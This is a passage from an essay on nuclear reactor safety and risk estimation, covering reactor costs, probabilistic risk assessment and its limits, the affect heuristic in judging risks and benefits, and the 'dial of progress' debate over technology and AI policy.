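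The safety gain was worth much less than the cost overrun. Suppose an accident costs $100 billion, as at the invented Plants A and B, and the AP1000 replaces a plant with a 1-in-20,000 yearly risk of one. The new reactor would avoid about $5 million of expected harm a year, or $300 million over sixty years. The overrun at Vogtle was more than $10 billion per reactor.

### Small reactors, large bills

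China has now built Lidsky's reactor at about the largest size he thought possible. Its HTR-PM plant, which began commercial operation in December 2023, has two gas-cooled reactors that each produce 250 megawatts of heat. Earlier that year, engineers cut off the cooling to each reactor while it was running at 200 megawatts, and both cooled down on their own. But the plant took 11 years to build.

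Small reactors have a cost problem, even if they do well in safety tests. A common engineering rule of thumb is that a plant's cost rises with its capacity to the power of 0.6. By that rule, a reactor a twelfth the size costs about 22% as much, so twelve of them cost 2.7 times as much as the large one they replace. If each doubling of the number built cut the cost by 15%, a factory would have to make about 70 before they were as cheap per megawatt as the large one. Lidsky expected savings on safety systems to close much of the gap. Weinberg and colleagues were less sure, because each small reactor needs its own instruments and controls.

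Early cost estimates support the sceptics. A group of utilities in the western United States cancelled six small NuScale reactors in 2023, after the estimated cost reached $9.3 billion for 462 megawatts, or about $20,000 per kilowatt, compared with about $16,000 for Vogtle. The NRC approved a larger version of the NuScale reactor in May 2025, which may bring the cost down. In the same month Ontario approved four 300-megawatt reactors with passive cooling, the first of which Canada's regulator had licensed for construction in April. The budget is C$20.9 billion, or roughly US$12,500 per kilowatt. If the builders keep to it, the reactors will cost less per kilowatt than Vogtle, but still well over half as much.

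Another objection is that rules written for light-water reactors can hold back safer ones. The New Atlantis points out that the NRC developed its licensing process for reactors built on site, one at a time, so factory production would need new rules for transport and assembly. Weinberg and colleagues thought that passive reactors could compete only if regulators dropped requirements that such reactors didn't need. German regulators had done some of this by ruling that most equipment outside a small gas-cooled reactor could be ordinary commercial grade.

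The NRC has become more accommodating. In December 2025 its staff finished the safety review of TerraPower's planned sodium-cooled reactor in Wyoming, about a year and a half after accepting the application, and in March 2026 the agency authorised construction. The reactor will use metal fuel, as EBR-II did. The October 2026 rule that lets applicants use test data from government-supervised reactors also brings American licensing a little closer to Lidsky's idea of proving safety by experiment. These changes make it harder to blame the rules if small reactors remain expensive.

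### Safer, but not cheaper

So far, engineers have greatly reduced the estimated risk of reactors without reducing their cost. The AP1000 has a lower calculated risk than Plant B, the ideal redesign in the first section, but Plant B was supposed to be affordable once its owner had built ten. Most of the AP1000's extra cost came from delays and rework, which suggests that it was not simply the price of added safety. A well-run project might deliver the same safety for much less. China's first AP1000s were also years late, but the country has gone on to build more reactors based on the design.

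Lidsky was therefore right that better reactors were possible and that the industry had reasons to ignore them. Whether choosing them earlier would have saved nuclear power is much less clear. Britain is a partial test, because it ordered gas-cooled reactors from 1965 onwards. They could still melt, but their large graphite cores heat up slowly, so operators have more time. The first one ordered, Dungeness B, took 18 years to produce electricity, and Britain later switched to a light-water design for Sizewell B.

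Even a reactor that can't melt down would not settle every argument about nuclear power. In *Reimagining Nuclear Engineering*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, two nuclear engineers write that designers responded to Three Mile Island by trying to make reactors "idiotproof". They accept that this led to better designs but say it did little about the field's other problems, including waste, harm to mining communities and public distrust.

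## Whether anyone can know that a risk is near zero

The estimate that an AP1000 will suffer core damage only once in 2 million years comes from a calculation, since no AP1000 has run for even ten years. The claim that engineers can bring a reactor's risk near zero depends on such calculations. People have argued about how far to trust them since the first large one appeared in 1975.

### Multiplying failures

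Engineers know a lot about how often pumps and valves fail, but they have very few melted cores to study. Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) therefore uses what is known about component failures to estimate the risk of an accident. Analysts list the chains of failures that could cause one and work out the probability of each.

Analysts draw two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with a first failure, such as a broken pipe, and follows what happens as each safety system works or fails. A fault tree starts with the failure of one of those systems and works back to the broken parts and human mistakes that could cause it. If several things must all go wrong to cause a failure, analysts multiply their probabilities. If any one would be enough, analysts add the probabilities, which is accurate enough when they are small.

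Suppose a plant loses its outside electricity once every ten years on average. Two diesel generators can then power the emergency pumps, and another pump runs on the reactor's steam. All the pumps send their water through one valve, which an operator might close by mistake.

| Failure | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Both generators fail | 1/50 × 1/50 | 1 in 2,500 |
| Steam-driven pump fails | n/a | 1 in 20 |
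| All the pumps fail | 1/2,500 × 1/20 | 1 in 50,000 |
| Operator closes the valve | n/a | 1 in 10,000 |
| No water reaches the core | 1/50,000 + 1/10,000 | about 1 in 8,300 |
| Core damage, per year | 1/10 × 1/8,300 | about 1 in 83,000 |

Five-sixths of the risk comes from the valve. A third generator would reduce the total by only about a sixth, while a cheap lock on the valve might remove most of it. The valve would still be the largest source of risk even if every failure were twice as likely as the table lists.

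The total is less reliable. Suppose nobody thought to list a flood that, once in 5,000 years, would cut the outside power and disable the generators and the steam-driven pump. The real risk is then about 1 in 4,700 a year, almost 18 times the calculated figure, even though every number in the table is correct.

### The Reactor Safety Study

In 1972 Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at MIT, proposed to do this for whole power stations. The AEC had recruited him because it wanted to show the public that serious accidents were very unlikely. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* reports that Stephen Hanauer, an AEC adviser, liked the plan but wondered whether they dared to start before they knew how to do it. *Your Book Review* recounts that James Ramey, an AEC commissioner, said in 1973 that he would oppose publication if the study showed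 even one death.

About 60 people worked on the project, which took three years and cost about $4 million. They analysed two reactors in detail and applied the results to the 100 that they expected to be running by about 1980. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also known by its report number, WASH-1400, gave these estimates:

| Event | Estimated chance per year |
|---|---|
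| Core melt at one reactor | 1 in 20,000 |
| Core melt at any of 100 reactors | 1 in 200 |
| Accident at any of 100 reactors that soon kills at least 1,000 people | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Worst accident considered, with 3,300 early deaths, at one reactor | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |

The executive summary stated that a reactor accident was as likely to kill 1,000 people as a meteor striking an American town or city. This comparison left out deaths from cancer years after a reactor accident. People have also confused the figures. The AEC's chair told Congress in January 1974 that the odds of a significant meltdown were below one in a million, but the published estimate for a core melt at a single reactor was 50 times that figure.

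### Eleven valves at Browns Ferry

The cable fire at Browns Ferry broke out on 22 March 1975, after Rasmussen's team had circulated a draft of its study but before it published the final version. In 1977 the NRC asked the physicist Harold Lewis to lead a review of the study by a group that included critics and defenders. *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978) called the fire the most serious accident yet at an American commercial water-cooled reactor.

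Builders had broken the rules on keeping cables apart, so one fire disabled several safety systems that were supposed to be independent. Operators needed the reactor's relief valves to keep the pressure low. Seven of the eleven valves failed early, and the other four failed after five and a half hours. At that point only a small pump, meant for driving the control rods, was replacing the water that boiled away, and it could not have kept up for long. Workers repaired the valves in time. Lewis and colleagues credited the plant's staff, who improvised well, with saving the reactor.

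The Reactor Safety Study had not treated fire as an important cause of accidents. Its final version estimated that fires like this one would cause a core melt once in 100,000 reactor-years, adding about 20% to the total risk. To reach such figures, Rasmussen's team treated the failure of the last four valves as random and calculated a 63% chance that they would have failed sooner than they did. But Lewis and colleagues explained that the valves ran on compressed air and failed because the supply had run out. They pointed out that, by the same method, a car that had just gone 250 miles on a full tank would have a 15% chance of going 500 miles on the next one.

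### Too high or too low?

Lewis and colleagues thought PRA was sound in principle and wanted the NRC to use it more, but they could not tell whether the study's figure for core melts was too high or too low. Rasmussen's team had made some pessimistic assumptions, such as giving operators little credit for improvising, and some optimistic ones about common-cause failures. The team claimed accuracy to within a factor of five either way, but the reviewers were certain that this range was too narrow.

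The reviewers' best example was the chance that three neighbouring control rods would all fail to go in. A single rod fails about 1 time in 10,000. All three fail together 1 time in a trillion if they fail independently, but 1 time in a million if 1% of failures affect every rod. Rasmussen's team did not know which was closer to the truth, so it multiplied the two probabilities and took the square root, which gave 1 in a billion. The reviewers wrote that the arbitrariness of this procedure "boggles the mind". An ordinary average of the two probabilities gives about 1 in 2 million, which is 500 times higher.

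The power industry's research institute, EPRI, had also reviewed the study and raised mostly the same issues. But *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* argues that the study could have understated the risk by a factor of four at most and had probably overstated it. So the reviewers disagreed about how those issues affected the risk estimate.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1979) accepted the Lewis group's findings that January and disowned the executive summary. Two months later, a stuck valve and confused operators ruined the reactor at Three Mile Island. Rasmussen's team had identified small leaks and operator error as major sources of risk, and six months before the accident Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC was giving these risks too little attention. NRC historian Thomas Wellock writes in the agency's *The Reactor Safety Study* that the accident "destroyed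 a reactor, but it saved a report". Official inquiries called for more use of probabilistic risk assessment, and by 1982 the NRC was using it to review licences and decide what to inspect.

Frank von Hippel, a member of the Lewis group, had a more basic doubt about whether anyone could use PRA to show with high confidence that the risk of a core melt was well below the limit that experience had already set.

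### The rule of three

That limit is easy to calculate. Let *p* be the chance of an accident in one reactor-year, and suppose that *n* reactor-years have passed without one. The chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest risk that is still reasonably compatible with the record, statisticians usually look for the *p* at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

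Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is nearly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*. So *p* is about 3/*n*, a result known as the rule of three.

By 1975, reactors of the kinds that Rasmussen's team studied had run for about 200 reactor-years without a core melt. That record could show only that the risk was below 3 in 200, or 1 in 67, per reactor per year. The study's estimate was 300 times lower, and confidence in that figure came entirely from calculation.

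The table shows how long a clean record would have to be to support lower figures.

| Risk per reactor-year | Reactor-years needed without an accident | Time needed by 400 reactors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 75 years |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 750 years |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | 7,500 years |
| 1 in 2,000,000 (the AP1000 estimate) | 6 million | 15,000 years |

Showing with 95% confidence that the risk of an accident is below 1 in 1,000,000 per reactor-year would take 3 million reactor-years with no accidents, or about 4.7 million with one. Airlines, by contrast, now make 3 million jet flights in about a month.

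The rule is more useful for parts of a reactor, because operators test them often. Rasmussen's team counted about 2,000 times that reactors' emergency shutdown systems had to work, and used them to put an upper limit of roughly 1 in 1,000 on the chance of failure. PRA combines many probabilities like this into a very small one. Each may rest on good data, but data on separate parts are little help in estimating how often they fail together.

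### Counting melted cores

Jack Devanney, a critic of radiation rules, thinks the nuclear industry misled the public by promising less than one accident in a million reactor-years. According to Crawford's summary, Devanney counts three major disasters (Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima) in under 15,000 reactor-years and expects about one per 3,000 in future. Three in 15,000 is one per 5,000, but three reactors melted down at Fukushima, so counting reactors instead of sites gives five, or one per 3,000.

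His total is also out of date. The world had accumulated nearly 15,000 reactor-years by the Fukushima accident in 2011. About 400 reactors have been running since then, so the total is now roughly 20,000.

| What to count | Number | Rate in 15,000 reactor-years | Rate in 20,000 reactor-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sites | 3 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 6,700 |
| Sites, without Chernobyl | 2 | 1 in 7,500 | 1 in 10,000 |
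| Melted cores | 5 | 1 in 3,000 | 1 in 4,000 |
| Melted cores, without Chernobyl | 4 | 1 in 3,750 | 1 in 5,000 |

Counting cores is the fairer comparison with estimates for a single reactor, but the three at Fukushima were not independent accidents. An earthquake cut the plant's outside power, and a wave about 14 metres high then came over the sea walls and flooded the backup generators that had taken over. In 1978, Lewis and colleagues listed tsunamis among the likely common causes of failure. According to *Your Book Review*, the plant's owner considered higher walls but rejected them, and its managers avoided visible improvements because they feared these would make nuclear power look unsafe.

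There is a good case for leaving out Chernobyl when judging other designs, because its reactor could surge in power in a way that ordinary water-cooled reactors cannot, and it had no Western-style containment building. Strictly, the operating years of reactors of its type should come out too, though they are a small part of the total. But people can find a reason to exclude every accident, since operators have had better training since Three Mile Island and owners have improved flood defences since Fukushima. Even if everything up to 2011 is irrelevant, there have been only about 6,000 reactor-years since then without a core melt. By the rule of three, that shows only that the risk is below 1 in 2,000 per reactor-year.

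Three accidents are also too few to give a precise rate. With three in 20,000 reactor-years, the 95% range runs from about 1 in 2,300 to 1 in 32,000 per reactor-year. The Reactor Safety Study's estimate of 1 in 20,000 falls inside that range, but it covered only American reactors. Those reactors have had one core melt in very roughly 5,000 reactor-years. If the study was right, the chance of at least one by now was about 1 in 5, so the American record doesn't refute it. If the worldwide risk were 1 in 1,000,000, the chance of three accidents would have been about 1 in 750,000, so Devanney is right that anyone who promised a risk that low was wrong.

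### Why airliners are different

Airliners seem to be an exception to this, because regulators approve new ones partly on the basis of calculated failure rates, and they then prove about as reliable as predicted. Downer (2024), in *Rational Accidents*, tries to explain why. He thinks it should be impossible to establish such reliability in advance, because engineers' tests and models always rest on assumptions, some of which will be wrong in ways that nobody notices. Backups don't solve the problem, because a system that chooses between two disagreeing sensors can itself choose wrongly.

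Downer (2017) argues in *The Aviation Paradox* that airliners became reliable through long service. Airlines fly so many hours that hidden faults show up, investigators find the causes, and manufacturers correct them. Manufacturers also change their designs slowly, so most of what they learned from the last aircraft applies to the next. Reliability calculations for a new aircraft are accurate because it closely resembles old ones with a known record. Downer argues that this knowledge does not carry over to reactors, which are few and varied and can't have many accidents for engineers to learn from.

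A failure in January 2024 shows the airlines' advantage. A panel blew out of a Boeing 737 in flight, leaving a hole beside seats that happened to be empty. Downer calls it a very close call in *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*. But nobody died, investigators had an almost intact aircraft to examine, and airlines could check the same panel on other planes.

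If Downer is right, the kind of redesign that Lidsky wanted has a drawback. The more a new reactor differs from existing ones, the less we can learn about it from their record. Plant B, the much safer replacement in the first section's example, would start with no reactor-years. An owner might reasonably prefer a familiar reactor with a known risk of 1 in 10,000 to a new one with a calculated risk of 1 in 20,000, though probably not to one with a calculated risk of 1 in 1,000,000.

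Downer's contrast may be too sharp, because reactor operators can also learn from small failures. *Your Book Review* cites research in which the rate of these failures fell by more than a factor of four after Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. Engineers can also stage some accidents at full scale, as they did in Idaho and China. These tests show whether a reactor survives a particular accident, but not how often unforeseen accidents will happen. Factory production would also help, because a thousand identical small reactors would accumulate 30,000 reactor-years in 30 years. A clean record over that time would support a risk below 1 in 10,000.

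### When the argument may be wrong

A tiny calculated probability assumes that the calculation is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how much this can matter. Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the event that the argument is sound. Then:

P(*X*) = P(*X* if *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* if not *A*) × P(not *A*)

An expert's report gives only P(*X* if *A*). Suppose this is 1 in a billion. The report looks solid, so a reader puts the chance of a serious flaw at 1 in 1,000, and the chance of catastrophe if there is such a flaw at only 1 in 1,000. The second half of the formula then comes to 1 in a million, a thousand times the reported risk, so nearly all the danger comes from the possibility that the report is wrong.

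For the AP1000, suppose that a serious flaw in the analysis would mean that its real risk is 1 in 10,000 a year, like that of the worst older plants:

| Chance that the analysis is seriously flawed | Overall risk of core damage per year |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 2,000,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 1,700,000 |
| 1 in 100 | about 1 in 670,000 |
| 1 in 10 | about 1 in 96,000 |

Nobody knows which row is right, but serious mistakes are not rare. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 medical papers if all papers got as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. Hospital staff give the wrong dose about 1% to 2% of the time, even though lives depend on it. In 1999 NASA lost a spacecraft on its way to Mars because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

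Ord and colleagues say an argument can fail in three places: the background theory, the model that applies it to the case, and the arithmetic. If each has a 1-in-1,000 chance of being wrong, the argument has about a 3-in-1,000 chance of being wrong. The control-rod estimate in the Reactor Safety Study failed because of its model. The arithmetic was right, but the team had no good reason to combine its two models the way it did.

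*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) gives the extreme example of the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva that some people feared would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. In a talk at Oxford, the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10^−40. No human argument is reliable enough to justify that number, though the collider may well be perfectly safe.

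Ord and colleagues agree that, in general, an error could just as easily make a risk estimate too high as too low, but when the reported risk is almost zero, nearly any correction will raise it. Their argument therefore applies strongly to the Reactor Safety Study's estimate of 1 in 1,000,000,000 for the worst accident, but much less to its estimate of 1 in 20,000 for a core melt, which the Lewis group thought could be wrong in either direction.

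The argument also doesn't make low risks unknowable. A second argument that a risk is low, if it doesn't share the first one's assumptions, reduces the chance that both are wrong. If each has a 1-in-1,000 chance of a flaw and the flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million. But two analysts who learned the same methods and use the same failure data may make the same mistake.

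A possible flaw in a risk analysis matters more when the stakes are higher. Suppose there is a 1-in-10 chance that the analysis of Plant B is flawed and that its real risk is 1 in 10,000. Its overall risk then rises from 1 in 1,000,000 to about 1 in 92,000, and its expected harm rises from $0.1 million to about $1.1 million a year. Giving up a tenth of its output to cut that risk tenfold would still cost $40 million a year and avoid only about $1 million of harm. The owner was therefore right to run the plant at full power, even though the risk was 11 times the original estimate. But if the accident could kill a billion people, an extra 1-in-a-million chance of it would mean 1,000 expected deaths.

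### What is easier to know

PRA can be useful even when its totals are wrong, because engineers can use it to find weak points. In one of the two reactors that Rasmussen's team studied, the largest single contributor to core melts was a problem with a check valve, which lets water flow only one way. According to Lewis and colleagues, the owners of reactors with that weakness had dealt with it by 1978. In the other reactor, an automatic switch that stopped certain pumps made one kind of core melt ten times less likely, and many similar plants didn't have the switch. People could see that these weaknesses were worth fixing even if they doubted the estimate of 1 in 20,000. The NRC came to use PRA mostly to find weak points, though PRA can rank only the dangers that analysts have listed.

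A limit on how much harm an accident can do is often easier to establish than how often the accident will happen. Reactor fuel can't explode like a bomb, for example, no matter how often pumps and valves fail. A reactor with a twelfth of the power also holds roughly a twelfth as much of the short-lived radioactive material. The Reactor Safety Study applied this reasoning to sabotage. It had no method for estimating how often saboteurs would succeed, but it concluded that sabotage could do no more harm than the worst accident it had already considered.

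Such arguments need fewer assumptions than a long chain of failure rates, so they are usually easier to check, but the assumptions can still be wrong. The study treated the pools where plants store used fuel as a minor danger, partly because a pool would hold on average only about 5% as much radioactivity as the core. At Fukushima, workers had moved Unit 4's whole core into its pool for maintenance, alongside years of used fuel. Officials feared that the pool would run dry, and their worst case included evacuating the 35 million people of greater Tokyo. Five days after the earthquake, a helicopter crew saw that the pool still held water.

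## Why separate questions about technology get merged into one

An analyst can estimate the chance that a reactor melts down without estimating the value of its electricity, and vice versa. Most people have to form an opinion about nuclear power without estimating either, and they tend to let their view of the risk settle their view of the benefit, or the reverse. Some commentators think something similar happens in public debate, where a warning about one technology turns people against many.

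### Dangerous, therefore useless

In a 1978 survey about thirty activities and technologies, Fischhoff and his colleagues found that the more beneficial people thought something was, the less risky they thought it was. This is surprising because people usually ban or abandon things that are both dangerous and useless, so the dangerous things still in use ought to be mostly useful ones. Alhakami and Slovic (1994), in *A psychological study of the inverse relationship between perceived risk and perceived benefit*, found the same pattern with two different measures. People tended to judge a technology useful and safe if they liked it overall, and useless and dangerous if they disliked it.

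Many people in these surveys seem to see no tradeoff between safety and benefit. They merge the questions of how dangerous and how valuable a technology is into one question, whether they are for it or against it. Someone who believed risk was a single dial would instead call nuclear power dangerous but valuable, and would expect a safer version to produce less.

Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000), in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, tested whether changing people's judgment of a technology's risks also changes their judgment of its benefits, and vice versa. Just over 200 students at the University of Oregon rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on a ten-point scale. They then read a short text about only the risks or only the benefits of each, and rated both again. One group read that nuclear plants had a good safety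 record and federal inspectors on site, and that even Three Mile Island had harmed nobody's health. Their average rating of nuclear power's risk fell from 7.48 to 6.61, and their average rating of its benefits rose from 5.25 to 6.02, though the text gave no information about benefits.

Many students did not react this way. The texts changed the targeted rating as intended in only half of the trials. Within that half, the other rating moved as the researchers had predicted 45% of the time, did not change 31% of the time and moved the opposite way 23% of the time. For nuclear power, the prediction held in 41% of those cases.

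The average effect is nevertheless reliable. *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues, 2022) repeated the experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain, following a plan published in advance. The table gives the average change, across all three technologies, in the rating that the text did not discuss.

| What participants read | Rating the text did not discuss | Average change on a ten-point scale |
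|---|---|---|
| The risk is high | Benefit | −1.01 |
| The risk is low | Benefit | +0.74 |
| The benefit is high | Risk | −0.62 |
| The benefit is low | Risk | −0.14 |

The last row is an exception, because reading that a technology is of little use did not make people think it was more dangerous. Finucane and colleagues had found the same exception for nuclear power and food preservatives. So persuading people that reactors are dangerous probably also makes the electricity seem less worth having, but arguing that the country doesn't need the electricity probably won't make reactors seem more dangerous.

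### Feeling or reasoning?

Finucane and colleagues think people derive both answers from their general feeling about a technology, a shortcut they call the affect heuristic. If so, people with less time to think should rely on this shortcut more. In a separate experiment, the researchers asked 54 psychology students in Western Australia to rate 23 items, from bicycles to nuclear power plants. About half the students had only 5.2 seconds for each rating.

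The researchers then calculated the correlation between each student's ratings of risk and benefit. A correlation of −1 means one always falls as the other rises, and 0 means there is no such relationship. The average was −0.45 under time pressure and −0.33 without it. With so few students, this difference was borderline statistically significant. For nuclear power plants, the correlation between students' ratings was −0.30 under time pressure and −0.07 without it, and neither figure differed significantly from zero. The time-pressure result is therefore much weaker evidence than the experiment with the texts, and Efendic and colleagues did not try to repeat it.

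People might also link risk and benefit by reasoning. Someone who learns that reactors are safer may conclude that reactors do more good on balance, which is sensible if "beneficial" means benefit minus harm. Efendic and colleagues point out that people may simply take "risky" to mean bad and "beneficial" to mean good. Neither they nor Finucane and colleagues measured whether feelings caused the shift.

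Skagerlund, Forsblad and colleagues (2020), in *The Affect Heuristic and Risk Perception*, ruled out another explanation, that people balance their risk and benefit ratings against each other because they give them side by side. Some Swedish adults rated only the risk of 64 activities, others rated only the benefit, and a third group rated both. The correlation between the average risk and benefit ratings was −0.86 when they came from different people and −0.85 when they came from the same people. But some of that correlation may reflect real differences between the activities, which included reading a book and taking ecstasy, since reading is safer and probably does people more good.

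Most people also keep the two questions partly separate. In the group that rated both, the average person's correlation between the two ratings was −0.50, so one rating accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in the other.

People judge safety measures in the same way as hazards. For the master's thesis *Revisiting and updating the risk-benefit link*, Frank (2022) surveyed about 350 people on topics that included the Covid-19 pandemic. Those who thought lockdowns riskier tended to think them less beneficial (a correlation of −0.48), and the same was true of Covid vaccines (−0.62). A person could reasonably think that lockdowns saved many lives and also did great damage, but the survey suggests that fewer people held both views than would have if they had judged risks and benefits separately.

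### A dial for the whole of progress

In *The Dial of Progress* (2023), Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes mainly about AI, describes a political version of this merging. Many AI researchers had just signed a statement that AI might cause human extinction. The economist Tyler Cowen and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen each responded with arguments that Mowshowitz found bizarrely poor. He thought both men were highly intelligent and meant well, so he looked for an explanation other than stupidity or bad faith.

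His theory is that they think public debate can't handle detail. On his account, they believe society has, in effect, one setting for how freely people may build and try things, from houses and power stations to AI. They think turning it down would ruin civilisation, and that anyone who warns about AI is turning it down for everything, whatever the specific warning. The resulting rules wouldn't prevent the danger either, because established companies would shape them to their own advantage. Ideally, people would support progress in general and make a narrow exception for extinction risks, but on this view the public can't manage that. Supporters of progress should therefore promote it in public and deal with the worst dangers quietly, through companies and officials.

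Mowshowitz's best evidence is an exchange between Cowen and another economist, Robin Hanson, on 31 March 2020. Hanson had proposed letting small groups choose to be infected with Covid under controlled conditions and then isolated, to reduce the total harm. Cowen had used the label "Hansonian Netherlands" for a country with a weak lockdown. Hanson objected that he had never argued for letting the disease spread unchecked. Cowen answered that his proposal would lead to that in practice, because it would be filtered through "public choice", the economists' term for how voters, politicians and officials pursue their own interests. "Only a very blunt set of messages can be sent," he wrote. Hanson asked whether merely allowing people this freedom would lead governments to let the pandemic spread unchecked, and Cowen said yes.

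Mowshowitz thinks this happened for most of the pandemic, with one side always wanting more restrictions, the other always wanting fewer, and few people asking which ones worked. But he says people did become more sensible over time about masks, cleaning surfaces, the difference between indoors and outdoors, and especially risky activities such as singing. He credits those who kept saying that they supported the sensible version of a measure and opposed the foolish one. Without them, he argues, those in charge would have had no reason to choose the sensible version.

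He agrees with the theory that something like a single dial exists in practice. He says he would turn it up as far as it would go, even given the danger from AI, because a richer and more hopeful society would make better decisions about that danger too. But he rejects the conclusion that people should therefore use bad arguments for a good cause. He offers several bargains instead, such as people who worry about AI campaigning harder for housing, energy and medicine, and people who believe in the dial no longer dismissing the danger in public.

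### What Cowen and Andreessen say for themselves

Neither man has put the theory in Mowshowitz's terms in the statements below, and some of those statements point to simpler explanations.

Andreessen comes closer to the dial theory. In his June 2023 essay, published by his firm a16z, he argues that a moral panic inflates what may be a legitimate concern and makes serious concerns harder to confront. Shin (2023), in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote 'Why AI will save the world'*, reports that he said he wrote it because a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington. Fortune (2023) reports that he also said even attempts to restrict "egregiously terrible" AI output would lead to demands for more and more censorship. The dial theory depends on this claim that narrow limits don't stay narrow.

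In October 2023, after Mowshowitz's essay, Andreessen published a manifesto that lists "existential risk", "sustainability", "tech ethics" and "risk management" as names for one sixty-year campaign against technology. Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) quotes the list. Someone who believes this thinks there are only two sides. But Andreessen appears to believe it sincerely, whereas Mowshowitz's theory is about people who see the distinctions and choose to ignore them in public.

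Cowen's stated reasons are mostly about prediction. In *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, an essay first published on his blog in March 2023, he tells Americans that they have lived through an unusual period without radical technological change. In passages quoted by Glasp, a site that collects readers' highlights, he adds that nobody foresaw what the printing press or fossil fuels would do. He thinks people who keep arguing about such things talk themselves into an illusion of predictability, and into pessimism, because destruction is easier to imagine than creation. In an interview quoted in The Book Haven's *Tyler Cowen*, he says he has never been convinced that AI will destroy the world. If he believes that, it could explain why he plays down the danger without any political strategy on his part.

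His argument has a weakness separate from the question of whether risk is a single dial. A comment on *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn* objects that uncertainty about a technology's long-run effects does not answer a technical warning about its immediate ones. Nobody in 1950 could have predicted what nuclear power would do to the world economy, but an engineer could have warned that a particular reactor might melt down.

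Readers of Mowshowitz's blog raised similar doubts. One thought it more likely that Cowen and Andreessen had decided what they wanted to believe and then found arguments for it. Another noted that Cowen makes careful distinctions on other subjects, such as immigration. Mowshowitz replied that the theory doesn't require people to avoid all nuance, which is fair but makes the theory harder to test. Hanson, whom the essay also described, complained that it misrepresented him, and Mowshowitz apologised for not checking and changed the wording. Mowshowitz had debated Hanson and still got the description partly wrong, so there is even more reason to be cautious about his account of Cowen's and Andreessen's private reasoning.

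### Who made the dial?

The theory could be wrong about Cowen and Andreessen but right about politics. One reader of the essay accepts that the Covid debate was crude but blames the people who led it. In this reader's account, leaders wrongly assumed that the public was too stupid for detail, and simplified their messages until they were false. They said that masks don't work when they meant that masks were scarce and that health workers needed them most. Later they said that masks work, when the evidence was favourable but incomplete. If this is right, the belief that public debate has only a single dial helps to make it so, because it leads leaders to give people only slogans to choose between.

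The reader's explanation and Cowen's predict much the same behaviour in a crisis, so it is hard to use the pandemic to decide between them. Other cases count against the broadest version of the theory. Another reader pointed out that most people want governments to control superweapons and don't think of such weapons as progress. A single setting for the whole society also can't explain why, in 1978, American utilities placed their last nuclear orders of that era while Congress deregulated the airlines, which went on growing.

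People may still merge questions within one technology, or between technologies that seem alike. Clara Collier, the editor of the magazine *Asterisk*, gives an example in *The EA-Progress Studies War is Here, and It's a Constructive Dialogue!*, her June 2024 exchange with Crawford. She calls the overregulation of American nuclear power in the 1970s a terrible mistake, and thinks the fear behind it grew out of reasonable worries about a different technology, nuclear weapons, and the fallout from testing them. Regulation was only one of several causes of nuclear power's troubles, but Collier's point about fear doesn't depend on how much it contributed.

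She thinks warnings about AI are worth making, but she can imagine the people who give them, including many of her colleagues, making the same mistake. The most persuasive part of the dial theory is her point that when someone tries to make the public take a real risk seriously, "it's hard to control the magnitude of the response."

### Many dials

Collier belongs to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. Many of its members favour differential technology development, an idea she traces to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Its supporters say that people can influence which technologies arrive first, and should speed up protective ones relative to dangerous ones. Collier's example is to push research towards vaccines for neglected tropical diseases and away from tools for making biological weapons. Differential development holds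 that technologies can be sped up or slowed down separately. If they could only be sped up or slowed down together, Collier says, speeding them up would naturally look better.

In 1984, Alvin Weinberg and his colleagues made a proposal of this kind, asking for about $500 million to build a reactor with passive safety. They wanted one type of nuclear power to advance faster and did not want less nuclear power overall.

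Jason Crawford, who treats safety as a part of progress, agrees with Collier on the principle. "There is not a single dial of progress," he writes, and he thinks people should steer progress. His doubts are about how to do this in practice. He asks how anyone can know in advance which technologies will do more good than harm, and which programmes will favour the right ones. He thinks people can sometimes answer these questions, and mentions the biologist Kevin Esvelt's work on synthetic biology. But he hears many more people praise the idea in general than work out what it would mean in a particular field. Without that work, he says, the desire to steer soon turns into calls to slow, pause or halt a whole field, and he thinks this is happening with AI.

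Collier replies that Bostrom proposed steering because he thought bans would fail. She adds that he thought people might need to build advanced AI sooner for protection against self-replicating nanotechnology, a detail that helps Crawford's case more than hers. Crawford takes it as a good example of how hard it is to predict which danger will matter most. A government that had followed Bostrom's advice would have sped up a technology that Collier's colleagues now consider one of the most dangerous.

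The idea works best when its supporters can name the device they want. According to Collier, very little of Esvelt's work is about regulation. It includes security checks for machines that make DNA, monitoring of wastewater for new viruses, and ultraviolet lamps that kill germs in the air. Collier once told friends that people in Crawford's movement might fund research on the lamps, because ordinary colds and flu keep so many people off work. About two days later, Crawford posted the same argument. Her friends wanted the lamps in case of an artificial plague and he wanted them for everyday illness, but they could support the same research without agreeing on how much to fear biotechnology.

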